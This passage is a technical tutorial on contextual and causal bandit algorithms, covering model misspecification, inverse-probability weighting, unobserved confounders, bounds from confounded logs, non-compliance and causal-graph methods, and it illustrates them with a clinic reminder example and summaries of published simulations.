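LinUCB's headline gain over epsilon-greedy was 12.5%, but running UCB separately in the five groups gained 11.6%, so most of the improvement came from using the groups. Sharing coefficients between articles slightly reduced clicks when data were plentiful and increased them considerably when data were scarce. Each figure comes from a single run, and a replay can't show whether visitors would change their habits after weeks of personalised news.

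### How assignment can mislead the model

Suppose the clinic has learned to send A to patients under 40 and B to everyone else. A's average approaches 0.55 and B's approaches 0.75, a difference of 0.20, although the effect in the whole population is 0.10. Age is now a confounder, and the clinic can't adjust for it with new data because it no longer sends both reminders to any age group. It has to rely on older data or a model that extrapolates.

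*Tractable contextual bandits beyond realizability* (Krishnamurthy, Hadad and Athey, 2020) shows how a slightly wrong model can then undo what the algorithm has learned. In its example, the context is a number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Arm 1 has a mean reward of 0 when the context is at most 0.5 and 1 when it is higher, while arm 2 always has a mean reward of 0.5. The researcher fits a straight line for each arm. When the arms are assigned at random, the best-fitting line for arm 1 predicts a reward of 0.5 exactly where the true mean jumps, so the wrong model still leads to the right choices.

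With those choices, the algorithm uses arm 1 only for contexts above 0.5, where the mean reward is always 1. A line fitted to these data is flat at 1, so the model now predicts that arm 1 is better everywhere. If the algorithm acts on this prediction, it loses 0.5 per round in half of all contexts. In simulations with LinUCB, regret per round fell at first and then rose again as the algorithm's assignments shifted the data.

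Krishnamurthy and colleagues propose a remedy, Epsilon-FALCON, which assigns arms uniformly at random for a fixed fraction of each epoch. It then accepts only models that fit these random data nearly as well as the best model in the class. This keeps the estimates close to those a fully randomised experiment would give, but the random rounds reduce reward for as long as the algorithm runs.

None of these remedies removes the loss caused by using a wrong model. If predictions from the best model in the class can be off by up to $\varepsilon$, Foster and Rakhlin add a term of order $\varepsilon\sqrt{K}\,T$ to SquareCB's regret bound, and *Adapting to Misspecification in Contextual Bandits* (2021) gives a guarantee of the same form. For two reminders, 10,000 patients and an error of 0.01, the term is about 141 attendances, ignoring constant factors, and it grows in proportion to the number of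 patients.

### Balancing the contexts

Another approach, the balanced contextual bandit, applies inverse probability weighting to the data before fitting the model. In *Estimation Considerations in Contextual Bandits*, Dimakopoulou, Athey and Imbens (2017) tested this in a simulation where the early contexts were unrepresentative. Each context was a pair of numbers $(x_0, x_1)$ from standard normal distributions. With $r = \frac12(x_0+1)^2 + \frac12(x_1+1)^2$, the three arms had mean rewards of $r$, 1 and $2 - r$. The first arm is best for about 65% of contexts. But the first 50 contexts all came from a small area around $(-1, -1)$, where $r$ is close to zero and the first arm has the lowest mean reward.

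The algorithms then assigned arms to 500 further contexts in batches of 10. Some algorithms fitted a correct model with squared terms, and others fitted a wrong one with linear terms only. *Balanced Linear Contextual Bandits* (Dimakopoulou, Zhou and colleagues, 2018) repeated the test with 10,000 contexts and somewhat different algorithms. The table gives the percentage of simulations in which each algorithm found the best assignment that its model allowed.

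| Algorithm | Correct model, 500 | Wrong model, 500 | Correct model, 10,000 | Wrong model, 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thompson sampling | 66% | 38% | 84% | 39% |
| Thompson sampling with weights | 75% | 47% | 92% | 58% |
| UCB | 48% | 29% | 51% | 29% |
| UCB with weights | 52% | 29% | 79% | 30% |

With the wrong model and no weights, using twenty times as many contexts made almost no difference. Weights helped Thompson sampling because the algorithm occasionally tried the first arm outside the initial area, and the weights made those few outcomes count heavily. With the wrong model, UCB hardly ever tried the first arm there, so there were few outcomes to reweight. Even the most successful combination failed in 42% of simulations with the wrong model.

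The weights make estimates less precise. Suppose 100 younger patients each had a 0.9 chance of getting A and 100 older patients each had a 0.1 chance, and A went to 90 younger patients and 10 older ones. Weights of 1/0.9 and 1/0.1 restore an equal mix, but the ten older patients carry half the total weight. If outcomes are equally variable in both groups, the weighted average of these 100 outcomes is only as precise as a plain average of 36 outcomes. Limiting the weights improves precision. If the clinic treats every probability below 0.2 as 0.2, the weighted average is as precise as a plain average of 62 outcomes, but older patients make up a third of the weighted sample instead of half. Dimakopoulou and colleagues therefore describe the overall effect of weighting as ambiguous.

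The 2018 paper also compared the algorithms on 300 public classification datasets. Each algorithm was given an item's features, chose a category and was told only whether the choice was right. Weighted Thompson sampling did best overall, and even unweighted Thompson sampling beat weighted UCB. The data were real but involved no actual interventions, and 210 of the datasets had at most 1,000 items. The researchers tuned each algorithm's settings, and the weighted versions had one extra setting, which may explain part of their advantage.

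A simpler model can reduce the imbalance in the first place. In another simulation, Dimakopoulou and colleagues gave each person 102 characteristics. Two determined which arm was best, 51 changed the outcome equally under every arm, and 49 had no effect. When trained on randomly assigned data, ridge regression predicted outcomes as well as the lasso, a regression that sets many coefficients to exactly zero. In a bandit, however, the lasso had clearly lower regret. Ridge regression let all 102 characteristics influence the early assignments, and then had too little data to adjust for them. A clinic that picks its outcome model for its accuracy on last year's randomised data could therefore miss a difference that appears only once the model starts choosing the reminders.

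## Handling hidden causes of both choice and outcome

Adjusting for context can account only for recorded characteristics. A clerk may sense from a phone call which reminder a patient will respond to, but be unable to enter the reason in a database. If an algorithm chooses the reminder instead, it prevents confounding but discards what the clerk knew. *Bandits with Unobserved Confounders* (Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl, 2015) describes a hypothetical casino where this loss is large.

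### The greedy casino

The casino has two slot machines, M1 and M2. Half of the gamblers are drunk, and the lights blink half of the time, whoever is playing. Both facts influence which machine a gambler prefers, though the gamblers don't realise it. The casino does, and it has fitted the machines with sensors that adjust the chance of winning:

| Situation | Machine the gambler prefers | Chance of winning on M1 | Chance of winning on M2 |
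|---|---|---|---|
| Sober, lights steady | M1 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Sober, lights blinking | M2 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Drunk, lights steady | M2 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Drunk, lights blinking | M1 | 0.20 | 0.40 |

The four situations are equally likely, so gamblers who follow their inclination win (0.10 + 0.10 + 0.20 + 0.20)/4 = 15% of the time. A state inspector who sends gamblers to machines at random finds that M1 pays out (0.10 + 0.50 + 0.40 + 0.20)/4 = 30% of the time. M2 also pays out 30% of the time, which is the legal minimum. Gamblers who always play the machine they don't prefer would win (0.50 + 0.50 + 0.40 + 0.40)/4 = 45% of the time.

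A standard bandit algorithm ignores the gambler's preference, so both machines give it a mean reward of 0.30, and running it longer reveals no difference between them. Its cumulative regret as defined so far is zero because neither machine is better than the other, but it wins 0.15 less per play than a gambler who always plays the machine they don't prefer.

We can work out the 45% without seeing the payout table. Half of the gamblers prefer M1, so M2's average in the inspector's experiment combines two equal groups:

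$$0.30 = 0.5 \times 0.15 + 0.5 \times E[Y(\text{M2}) \mid \text{prefers M1}].$$

The missing term is 0.45. The same calculation works for M1 and requires both the 0.15 from observing gamblers and the 0.30 from randomising them.

### Choosing by intention

Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl propose interrupting the gambler just before the play, noting the intended machine $i$, and then choosing the arm

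$$\arg\max_a E[Y(a) \mid \text{intention} = i].$$

Their causal Thompson sampling applies this rule to two arms:

1. For each intention, use records of people who acted freely to set the starting estimate for following that intention.
2. Before each play, record the intended machine.
3. Among plays with that intention, compare the estimated success rates of following it and going against it.
4. Draw a rate for each machine from the Beta distribution for that machine and intention.
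5. Multiply the draw for the machine with the lower estimate by 1 minus the difference between the estimates. With estimates of 0.15 and 0.45, the multiplier is 0.7.
6. Play the machine with the higher result, and add the outcome to the record for that machine and intention.

Step 5 makes the rule greedier than ordinary Thompson sampling. The probability of assigning an arm no longer equals the probability that it is best, so an analyst who needs assignment probabilities has to include the multiplier when calculating them.

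The researchers simulated 1,000 runs of 1,000 plays and measured regret against a player who knows both the gambler's sobriety and the state of the lights. They also tried a second payout table, in which M1 looks better among gamblers who choose freely (0.40 against 0.15) and M2 looks better under randomisation (0.375 against 0.35). Going against the intention is again the best choice for everyone. The average regrets were:

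| Rule | Greedy casino | Second casino |
|---|---|---|
| Thompson sampling, ignoring intention | 150.5 | 83.6 |
| Thompson sampling, intention as context | 11.0 | 13.4 |
| Causal Thompson sampling | 0.9 | 4.7 |

The first row is close to a hand calculation. Ignoring intention loses 0.15 × 1,000 = 150 wins in the first casino. In the second, the better machine wins with probability 0.375 and the best strategy that uses intention wins with probability 0.45, so ignoring intention loses at least 75 wins, and the rest of the loss comes from learning. Individual runs differed by about 15 wins because of luck, so each average has a standard error of about 0.5.

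Recording the intended choice produced most of the improvement. Causal Thompson sampling gained a little more from the old records and the multiplier, but the simulations don't show how much each contributed. The algorithm also started with the exact success rates of free choices, whereas a real log would supply only estimates.

### Intention as a context

Judging by the middle row of the table, one could object that this is just a contextual bandit with the intended action as the context. That is correct as far as the algorithm goes, since LinUCB or SquareCB could take the intention as another feature without any counterfactual notation. Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl answer in a footnote that not every variable is suitable for controlling confounding, and that identifying the suitable ones requires understanding how the data arise. Their answer is more about the design of the experiment than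 the algorithm that runs it.

The designer first has to record each person's intended choice. In the casino, the causes that lead a gambler to M1 also affect the payout, so the machine a gambler intends to play provides information about those causes even if nobody can name them. For every patient, the clinic would have to ask the clerk which reminder they intend to send before showing them the algorithm's choice. Recording only the reminder actually sent would lose this information.

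The causal account also shows how to use old data. We can arrange the unknown means in a table with a row for each arm and a column for each intention. In last year's log everybody did what they intended, so the log fills only the cells where arm and intention agree. Forney, Pearl and Bareinboim (2017), in *Counterfactual Data-Fusion for Online Reinforcement Learners*, add earlier randomised trials that didn't record intentions. An arm's trial mean is the average of its row, weighted by how common each intention is, so each arm supplies one equation. With $K$ arms, the log fills $K$ of the $K^2$ cells and the trials supply $K$ equations, which leaves $K(K-2)$ unknowns. This is zero for two machines, which is why we could calculate the 45%, but for four machines it is 8 of the 16 cells.

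In a four-machine casino example, gamblers win 20% of the time when they follow their inclination, 40% when machines are assigned at random, and 60% when they play the best machine for each intention. Over 3,000 plays, an intention-based Thompson sampler that used only the log had an average regret of 65. Adding the trial data reduced this to 42.

Filling cells from a log assumes that people still form their intentions as they did when the log was recorded. If clerks know that software will overrule them, they may stop thinking about which reminder to send, and their stated intentions would no longer be comparable to last year's choices.

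Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee prove that the best rule using intention is never worse than the best rule without it, because a rule can always ignore the intention. The two are equally good if no hidden cause affects both the choice and the outcome. They can also be equally good when one does, as in the clinic, where the staff tended to send B to unreliable patients:

| Reminder sent | Staff intended A | Staff intended B |
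|---|---|---|
| A | 0.62 | 0.38 |
| B | 0.72 | 0.48 |

The 0.62 and 0.48 are last year's recorded rates. The other two rates follow from the trial rates of 0.5 and 0.6, since the staff intended each reminder for half of the patients. B is better by 0.1 in both columns, so the clinic should send B whatever the staff intended. Splitting the data by intention would only slow the clinic's learning. In the casino, by contrast, the intention determines which machine is better.

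### Bounds from confounded logs

A clinic may have a log of past choices but no trial. If the log includes the confounder, the clinic can adjust for it. Zhang and Bareinboim (2017), in *Transfer Learning in Multi-Armed Bandits*, derive the formula

$$E[Y \mid do(X = x)] = \sum_u E[Y \mid X = x, U = u]\,P(U = u),$$

where $U$ is the recorded context that the earlier decision maker used. With reliability on file, this gives 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.5 for reminder A.

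If a log doesn't record the confounder, even unlimited data can't determine an arm's mean reward under intervention. Zhang and Bareinboim describe two systems that generate identical logs, with a success rate of 0.9 for both arms. Under intervention, the success rates are still 0.9 in one system but 0.18 and 0.82 in the other.

The log does still limit the possible values. We can divide the people in it into those who chose arm $x$ and those who chose something else:

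$$E[Y(x)] = E[Y \mid X = x]\,P(X = x) + E[Y(x) \mid X \ne x]\,P(X \ne x).$$

The log reveals everything on the right except $E[Y(x) \mid X \ne x]$, the mean that arm $x$ would have produced for people who chose otherwise. If outcomes lie between 0 and 1, this mean does too. Setting it to each extreme gives

$$E[Y \mid X = x]\,P(X = x) \;\le\; E[Y(x)] \;\le\; E[Y \mid X = x]\,P(X = x) + 1 - P(X = x).$$

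Half of the casino's gamblers chose M1, and 15% of those who did won. These data imply that if everyone played M1, the win rate would be at least 0.15 × 0.5 = 0.075 and at most 0.075 + 0.5 = 0.575. The true rate is 0.30. The gap between the bounds equals the share of gamblers who chose the other machine, so collecting more of the same data can't narrow it.

Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee credit these bounds to Manski's 1990 work and note that nobody can improve them without further assumptions or data. *Risk-Averse Multi-Armed Bandits with Unobserved Confounders* (2022) describes them as usually loose and tightens them by assuming that the distribution of the hidden cause is known. For instance, a clinic might know from a survey what share of its patients are unreliable without knowing which ones.

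### UCB with causal bounds

Treating the log's outcomes as if the algorithm had produced them is careless. Zhang and Bareinboim tested this with two arms whose true success rates were 0.66 and 0.36, a log of 5,000 choices and a run of 5,000 rounds. The average regret was about 1,500, which means the algorithm chose the worse arm in almost every round. KL-UCB had a regret of 18 without the log, and 0.5 when it took only the bounds from the log.

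Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee apply the bounds to UCB1 by restricting each arm's index to the interval $[l_x, r_x]$ that the log allows:

$$\text{new index} = \min\{\max\{\text{UCB1 index},\, l_x\},\, r_x\}.$$

Suppose last year's staff had sent A to 90% of patients and half of those patients attended. The bounds for A are then 0.45 and 0.55, so A's index can never exceed 0.55. The clinic can send A only when B's index falls below B's true rate of 0.6. By the UCB1 proof, this happens at most a few times on average, however long the run. The regret bound falls from 737 attendances to $(1 + \pi^2/3) \times 0.1$, or about 0.43, even though the clinic doesn't know B's rate in advance.

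The guarantee doesn't improve if the worse arm's upper bound is at or above the best arm's mean. The log from the first section, with its even split, gives bounds of 0.31 to 0.81 for A and 0.24 to 0.74 for B. Both upper bounds are above the best arm's mean of 0.6, so the regret bound stays at 737. At first the restriction favours A, the worse reminder. Both ordinary indices start above 0.81, so the clinic sends A until its index falls below 0.74, which takes about 180 patients if half of them attend. This makes little difference over 10,000 patients, because ordinary UCB1 would send A to several hundred of them anyway.

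In simulations by Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, the better arm had a mean of 0.4. When the gap was 0.3, the upper bound from the log for the worse arm was 0.3, and the restricted rule settled on the better arm almost immediately. When the gap was 0.1, the upper bound was 0.5, and the rule performed the same as ordinary UCB.

Using the same bounds more cleverly wouldn't help much in the second case. Zhang and Bareinboim prove that if an arm's upper bound is above the best mean, any consistent rule must still use that arm at the logarithmic Lai-Robbins rate. The bounds allow for the possibility that the arm is the best, and only experiments can rule that out.

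These bounds also can't rule out any option before the experiment starts. Ruling out option A in favor of option B would require A's upper bound to be below B's lower bound. But A's upper bound is at least the share of people who didn't choose A, and B's lower bound is at most the share who chose B. The second share can't be larger than the first, because the people who chose B are among those who didn't choose A.

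The log must also describe the population in the new experiment, and it won't if attendance has changed since last year. Its bounds are only estimates. With 10,000 records, the upper bound of 0.55 would have a standard error of only 0.005, but smaller logs need an allowance for error. In a simulation from *Efficient Transfer Learning via Causal Bounds* (2023), an allowance of 0.1 removed most of one arm's advantage, and the algorithm chose that arm almost as often as plain UCB did.

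### When people decline the assigned action

In many experiments, the algorithm can only assign an action, and the person decides whether to accept it. *Instrument-Armed Bandits* (Kallus, 2017) studies this problem, called non-compliance. Each person has a compliance type, which lists the treatment they would take under each possible assignment. Compliers, for example, take whatever they are assigned. The algorithm chooses an assignment without knowing the person's type, then observes the treatment taken and the reward. Unlike in the casino example, it learns about the person's inclination only after choosing the assignment.

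The assignment is an instrument, meaning it influences the treatment taken and affects the outcome only through that treatment. A hidden cause may still affect both the treatment taken and the outcome. An algorithm that credits each reward to the treatment taken, rather than the one assigned, therefore brings back the confounding that controlling the assignment was supposed to prevent.

In one of Kallus's examples, five in eight people are compliers. The others take treatment 1 when assigned 1 or 2, and treatment 2 when assigned 3. The mean rewards are:

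| Arm | Compliers who take it | Others who take it | If everybody took it | If everybody were assigned it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −4 | −0.875 | −0.875 |
| 2 | −1 | 0 | −0.625 | −2.125 |
| 3 | 0 | −2 | −0.75 | 0 |

Arm 1 is the best treatment for compliers, arm 2 is the best single treatment for the whole population, and arm 3 is the best one to assign. Assigning arm 3 works well because it leads the non-compliers to take treatment 2. Kallus defines four kinds of regret, which would all be equal if everybody complied:

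| Regret | Comparison | Loss per round from always assigning arm 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Intent-to-treat | The best arm to assign | 0 |
| Static treatment | The best single treatment, taken by everybody | −0.625 |
| Latent-class | The best treatment for each compliance type | 0.625 |
| Compliers' | The best treatment for compliers, counting only their outcomes | 0.625 |

UCB1 keeps intent-to-treat regret logarithmic if it credits each reward to the assigned arm, because the problem is then an ordinary bandit problem. Static treatment regret can be negative, so a low value doesn't show that the algorithm has found the best treatment. No algorithm can keep latent-class regret sublinear here, because compliers get their best treatment only from assignment 1 and the others only from assignment 3.

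An algorithm could keep compliers' regret low by assigning arm 1, but this adds 0.875 to intent-to-treat regret each round. Kallus proves that no algorithm, including the standard rules, can keep both regrets sublinear when the best arm to assign differs from the best treatment for compliers.

Kallus prefers compliers' regret for clinical trials, where finding the best treatment matters most and more people may comply once they see the evidence. A clinic that expects the same patients to keep declining some reminders has a good reason to prefer intent-to-treat regret, which counts the attendances the clinic actually loses.

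With two arms, the conflict disappears as long as nobody does the opposite of what the experimenter assigns. Suppose 70% of patients accept the assigned reminder, 15% always use A and 15% always use B. The assignment changes nothing for the last two groups, so compliers' regret and intent-to-treat regret are identical. If B raises attendance by 0.1 in every group, assigning B instead of A raises it by only 0.07. The number of patients needed to detect a gap grows with the inverse of its square, so the clinic needs about twice as many as it would if everyone complied. The clinic can recover the effect of the reminder itself by dividing 0.07 by 0.70, the increase in the share of patients who get B when B is assigned instead of A. If the effect varied between groups, this ratio would be the effect on compliers alone.

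For more arms, Kallus assumes that the average difference between any two treatments is the same for every compliance type. If $P_{zx}$ is the probability of taking treatment $x$ when assigned $z$, the mean reward from assigning $z$ is then $\sum_x P_{zx}\,\mu_x$. The algorithm estimates these probabilities and the mean reward of each assignment, then solves the equations for the treatment means $\mu_x$. It usually assigns the treatment with the highest estimate and occasionally explores. Kallus proves that its compliers' regret is logarithmic if the equations have a unique solution and the exploration rate suits the problem.

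In one simulated run with five arms, these algorithms' regret grew sublinearly for compliers but linearly by the intent-to-treat measure. UCB applied to the assigned arms showed the opposite pattern. The best treatment had a mean reward of 2, but 40% of people took it only when assigned something else, so assigning it produced a mean of only 1.2, while assigning any of three other arms produced 1.5. The guarantee doesn't cover the earlier three-arm example, where treatment 1's reward is 1 higher than treatment 3's for compliers but 2 lower for everyone else.

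## Using a causal graph to compare many interventions

So far the clinic has compared two or three reminders, learning about each one mainly by sending it. This becomes slow with dozens of possible interventions. If the interventions work through the same causes, the outcome of one can also be evidence about the others.

*Causal Bandits* (Lattimore, Lattimore and Reid, 2016) gives the example of a farmer who knows that her crop depends on temperature, a soil nutrient and moisture, but doesn't know how. Each season she can control at most one of them, for instance by using heat lamps or rain covers. The others vary with the weather, and she records them along with the yield. She has seven options, because she can set any one of the three variables to either of two values or leave them all alone.

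An ordinary bandit algorithm would treat these as seven unrelated arms. But if the farmer controls the temperature in a season that happens to be wet, the harvest also gives her evidence about irrigation. She sees the moisture only after she has chosen, so she can learn from it but can't use it to choose, as she could in a contextual bandit. Lattimore and colleagues call this a causal bandit problem. The arms are interventions on the variables of a known causal graph, and do() stands for leaving everything alone.

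### Learning from variables that nobody set

The simplest case is the parallel bandit, where $N$ yes-or-no variables each have an arrow to the reward and there are no other arrows. Variable $X_i$ equals 1 with probability $q_i$ when nobody sets it. Since it shares no cause with the reward,

$$P(Y \mid do(X_i = j)) = P(Y \mid X_i = j),$$

so watching is as good as intervening, provided that the value occurs often enough. The algorithm has four steps:

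1. For the first half of the $T$ rounds, leave everything alone and record all the variables.
2. For each setting $X_i = j$, average the rewards of the rounds in which it occurred.
3. Find the settings that occurred too rarely, and divide the remaining rounds equally among interventions that produce them.
4. Recommend the setting with the highest average.

What counts as too rare depends on a number $m(q)$. For a threshold $\tau$ between 2 and $N$, let $I_\tau$ be the set of variables that have a value with probability below $1/\tau$. Then

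$$m(q) = \min\{\tau : |I_\tau| \le \tau\}.$$

With a higher threshold, the algorithm has fewer rare settings to test but accepts fewer observations of the others. At $m(q)$ these two considerations balance. At most $m$ variables have a rare setting, and every other setting occurs in at least one observation round in $m$, on average. Each setting therefore ends up with roughly $T/(2m)$ observations or more, and Hoeffding's inequality gives a simple regret of order

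$$\sqrt{\frac{m(q)}{T}\log\frac{NT}{m(q)}}.$$

Suppose there are 50 causes. Of these, 48 are balanced, meaning that both values have probability 1/2, and the other two are always 0 unless someone intervenes. Only those two have a value with probability below 1/2, so $m(q) = 2$. In a run of 1,000 rounds, the first 500 show each balanced setting about 250 times. The only settings that never occur are the value 1 for the two fixed variables, and each of these gets 250 of the remaining rounds. (The algorithm has to estimate $q$. Estimated frequencies are rarely exactly one half, so it will usually calculate $m$ as 3, but it still picks the same two settings.)

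A rule that ignored the graph and divided the 1,000 rounds equally among the 100 settings would observe each setting ten times. For success rates near one half, the standard error of each average would be 0.16 instead of 0.03. This fivefold difference agrees with the theory, because the worst-case simple regret of rules that ignore the graph is at least of order $\sqrt{N/T}$, and $\sqrt{2/50}$ is one fifth.

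Lattimore and colleagues also prove that no strategy can do better than order $\sqrt{m/T}$ in the worst case, even if it uses the graph. Suppose that one of the $m$ variables with rare settings raises the success rate slightly when it equals 1, and the learner doesn't know which. Without intervention, each of these variables equals 1 in at most about $T/m$ rounds. The learner has only $T$ interventions, so at least half of the $m$ variables get no more than $2T/m$ of them. Each of those variables then has at most about $3T/m$ informative rounds, too few to detect an effect of order $\sqrt{m/T}$. If none of the variables ever varies without intervention, $m$ equals $N$ and using the graph doesn't improve the rate.

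In the simulations, the reward depended on only one variable, and the algorithms had no information about which one it was. The first $m$ variables changed only when an algorithm intervened on them, and the rest were equally likely to take either value. The simulations compared the causal algorithms with Successive Rejects, which ignores the graph and drops the weakest arms in stages. Over 10,000 simulations per setting, the causal algorithms' regret grew roughly with $\sqrt{m}$, while Successive Rejects' regret stayed the same. The causal algorithms did much better than Successive Rejects when $m$ was small, but worse when $m$ approached $N$.

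They lost their advantage because they ignore the rewards when deciding what to test, so they keep testing settings that are clearly poor. Lattimore and colleagues suggest dropping such settings during the second phase, which would help in typical cases but not in the worst case. Ignoring the rewards does help an analyst, though, because early luck can't influence how often the algorithm tests a setting, which avoids the bias in the earlier two-patient experiment.

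### Causes in several layers

Most graphs have variables that affect each other. Suppose reminders A and B differ only in how many patients open them, 40% for A and 60% for B. Of the patients who open a reminder, 80% attend, and of those who don't, 30% attend. The attendance rates are then the usual 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.5 for A and 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.6 for B. The graph is reminder → opening → attendance, and we assume for now that no hidden cause affects both opening and attendance. We can then learn how often B's openers attend just as well from a patient who opened A as from a patient who opened B.

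When the graph has several layers, observing before intervening is no longer always a good plan. Lattimore and colleagues describe a chain in which each variable copies the one before it and the first is always 0. We never see a 1 by observing, but we can learn what happens when any of the variables is 1 by setting the first to 1. In another example, $X_1$ affects both $X_2$ and the reward, and $X_2$ always copies $X_1$. However long we observe, we never see a round with $X_2 = 1$ and $X_1 = 0$, so we can't work out the effect of setting $X_2$ alone.

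Their general algorithm chooses interventions at random with fixed probabilities $\eta_a$ and uses every round to estimate every intervention's mean reward. Let $Z$ be the values of the reward's parents, meaning its direct causes in the graph, and let $Q(Z) = \sum_a \eta_a P(Z \mid a)$ be their distribution over the whole experiment. The estimate for intervention $a$ is

$$\hat\mu_a = \frac1T \sum_{t=1}^T Y_t\, R_a(Z_t)\, \mathbf{1}\{R_a(Z_t) \le B_a\}, \qquad R_a(Z) = \frac{P(Z \mid a)}{Q(Z)}.$$

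This is importance weighting, with the weights based on the parents' values instead of the action. Discarding rounds whose weights exceed $B_a$ introduces some bias but prevents a few rounds from dominating the estimate.

If the clinic tosses a fair coin for each patient, half of all patients open their reminder. To estimate A's attendance rate from all patients, the clinic weights openers by 0.4/0.5 = 0.8 and the others by 0.6/0.5 = 1.2. The expected estimate is 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3 × 1.2 = 0.5, which is A's true attendance rate, even though half of the patients got B.

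The difficulty of the problem now depends on the largest average weight,

$$m(\eta) = \max_a E_a\!\left[\frac{P(Z \mid a)}{Q(Z)}\right],$$

where $E_a$ is the average under intervention $a$. The simple regret is of order $\sqrt{m(\eta)\log(2T|\mathcal{A}|)/T}$, where $|\mathcal{A}|$ is the number of interventions. An equal split keeps $m(\eta)$ at or below $|\mathcal{A}|$, and a designer can find the best probabilities by convex optimisation before the run. For the two reminders, $m(\eta)$ is 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 1.2 = 1.04. If the clinic had 50 wordings with opening rates spread evenly between 40% and 60%, it would still be 1.04.

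However, the algorithm needs to know $P(Z \mid a)$ for every intervention. The clinic might have opening rates from earlier mailings for which it didn't record attendance, but many experimenters will have no similar data. In the simulations, the simpler parallel algorithm did better than the general one, despite having to estimate $q$ from the data.

### Causal UCB

The algorithms above minimise simple regret. If the clinic cares about the patients in the experiment, it can use causal UCB, which Lu, Meisami and colleagues (2019), in *Regret Analysis of Bandit Problems with Causal Background Knowledge*, designed for cumulative regret. It computes an upper confidence bound for each combination $z$ of the parents' values, then averages these bounds for each intervention:

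$$\text{index}_a = \sum_z P(Z = z \mid a)\left[\hat\mu_z + \sqrt{\frac{4 \ln T}{n_z}}\right].$$

Here $n_z$ is the number of earlier rounds in which the parents had the values $z$, and $\hat\mu_z$ is the average reward in those rounds. The rule then uses the intervention with the highest index.

For the two reminders, B's index is higher than A's whenever the bound for openers is higher than the bound for non-openers. The clinic therefore only has to learn whether patients who open the message attend more often. If the averages equalled the true rates, the rule would settle on B after about a dozen patients. In the same kind of calculation, ordinary UCB1 gave A to 877 of the 10,000 patients.

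Lu and colleagues prove that if the reward has $n$ parents with $k$ possible values each, the regret is of order $\sqrt{k^n T}$, up to logarithmic factors. A causal version of Thompson sampling has the same guarantee on average over its prior. Without the graph, an algorithm may have to compare as many as $(k+1)^N$ arms, because each of $N$ variables can be set to one of $k$ values or left alone.

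They also prove that ordinary UCB can suffer from this. In their example, only one of $N$ two-valued variables matters, but UCB treats all $3^N$ interventions as separate arms. Its regret is at least of order $\sqrt{3^N}\,T^{1/2-\epsilon}$ for any small positive $\epsilon$. With ten variables, $\sqrt{3^{10}}$ is 243, while the corresponding factor for causal UCB is $\sqrt2$.

One simulation imitates an email campaign at Adobe. The company controls the product, the purpose of the email and the time of day, which gives 80 possible interventions. Clicks depend directly on the length of the subject line, the template and the time of day, which have 12 combinations. Averaged over 20 runs, both causal algorithms had clearly lower regret than their ordinary versions. In another simulation, with 256 interventions and 16 combinations of the direct causes, the causal algorithms' regret was less than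 a third of the ordinary versions' within a few hundred rounds.

The simulations gave the causal algorithms an advantage by supplying the exact distribution of the reward's parents under every intervention, which ordinary UCB cannot use. The results therefore measure the combined value of the graph and those probabilities.

### Which interventions are worth trying

A graph can also rule out interventions before the first round. In the chain $X_1 \to X_2 \to Y$ with no hidden causes,

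$$E[Y \mid do(X_1 = x_1)] = \sum_{x_2} P(x_2 \mid do(X_1 = x_1))\, E[Y \mid do(X_2 = x_2)].$$

The right side is an average of the rewards from setting $X_2$, so it can't exceed the highest of them. Therefore, setting $X_2$ to its best value is at least as good as any setting of $X_1$. If the clinic could get everyone to open the message, 80% of patients would attend, which is more than any wording can achieve.

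This argument fails if a hidden cause links $X_2$ and $Y$. Suppose $X_1$ is whether the clinic lets patients choose between a morning and an afternoon appointment, $X_2$ is the time they get, and $Y$ is attendance. Mornings suit half of the patients and afternoons suit the other half, but the clinic doesn't know which time suits which patient. Patients attend 80% of suitable appointments and 40% of unsuitable ones. If the clinic gives everybody the same time, 60% attend, compared with 80% if it offers a choice, because everybody then picks a suitable time.

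Setting both variables also gives 60%, because the offer makes no difference once the clinic has fixed the time. So a bandit algorithm that always sets every variable it can would never find the best option. People's own choices carry information about the hidden cause, as the gamblers' intentions did in the casino, and overriding those choices loses that information.

Lee and Bareinboim (2018), in *Structural Causal Bandits*, give a criterion for deciding which sets of variables are worth setting. To test a set $S$:

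1. Delete every arrow into the variables in $S$, including arrows from hidden causes, because an intervention would cut them.
2. Start a "territory" that contains only $Y$. Considering only $Y$ and its direct and indirect causes, add any variable that shares a hidden cause with a member of the territory, and any variable that a member affects. Repeat until nothing changes.
3. List the variables outside the territory that have an arrow into it. This list is the border.

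The set $S$ is worth trying if and only if it equals the border. For the appointment example, the test gives:

| What the clinic sets | Territory | Border | Worth trying? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Time, attendance | Offer | No |
| The offer | Time, attendance | Offer | Yes |
| The time | Attendance | Time | Yes |
| Both | Attendance | Time | No |

Lee and Bareinboim show that every set that passes the test is strictly the best in some system with the same graph, so no more sets can be ruled out without data. If no hidden cause links $Y$ with any of its direct or indirect causes, only the set of $Y$'s parents passes.

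Sometimes it is best not to intervene. In one of their examples, a hidden coin toss $U$ determines $Z = 1 - U$, $X$ copies $Z$, and the reward is 1 when $X$ differs from $U$. The reward is always 1 if nobody intervenes, but only half of the time if someone sets $X$ to either value.

They tested the criterion on three simulated problems, with 300 repetitions each. The table shows the number of arms and the average cumulative regret for four ways of choosing which arms to include. The figures in the first column are for KL-UCB and the others are for Thompson sampling.

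| Arms included | No hidden causes, 1,000 rounds | Chain with a hidden cause of $X_2$ and $Y$, 1,000 rounds | Larger graph with hidden causes, 10,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only sets that pass the test | 4 arms, regret 3 | 4 arms, regret 16 | 16 arms, regret 91 |
| All interventions without redundant variables | 49 arms, regret 48 | 5 arms, regret 21 | 75 arms, regret 472 |
| All interventions | 81 arms, regret 72 | 9 arms, regret 43 | 243 arms, regret 1,469 |
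| All variables set at once | 16 arms, regret 12 | 4 arms, regret 272 | 32 arms, regret 2,785 |

Setting all the variables at once was acceptable in the problem without hidden causes. In the other two problems, it never used the best intervention, because that intervention wasn't among its arms. Trying every intervention eventually finds the best one, but in the larger graph its regret was 16 times as large as with the test. This is about the same as the ratio of the two methods' numbers of suboptimal arms (242 to 15).

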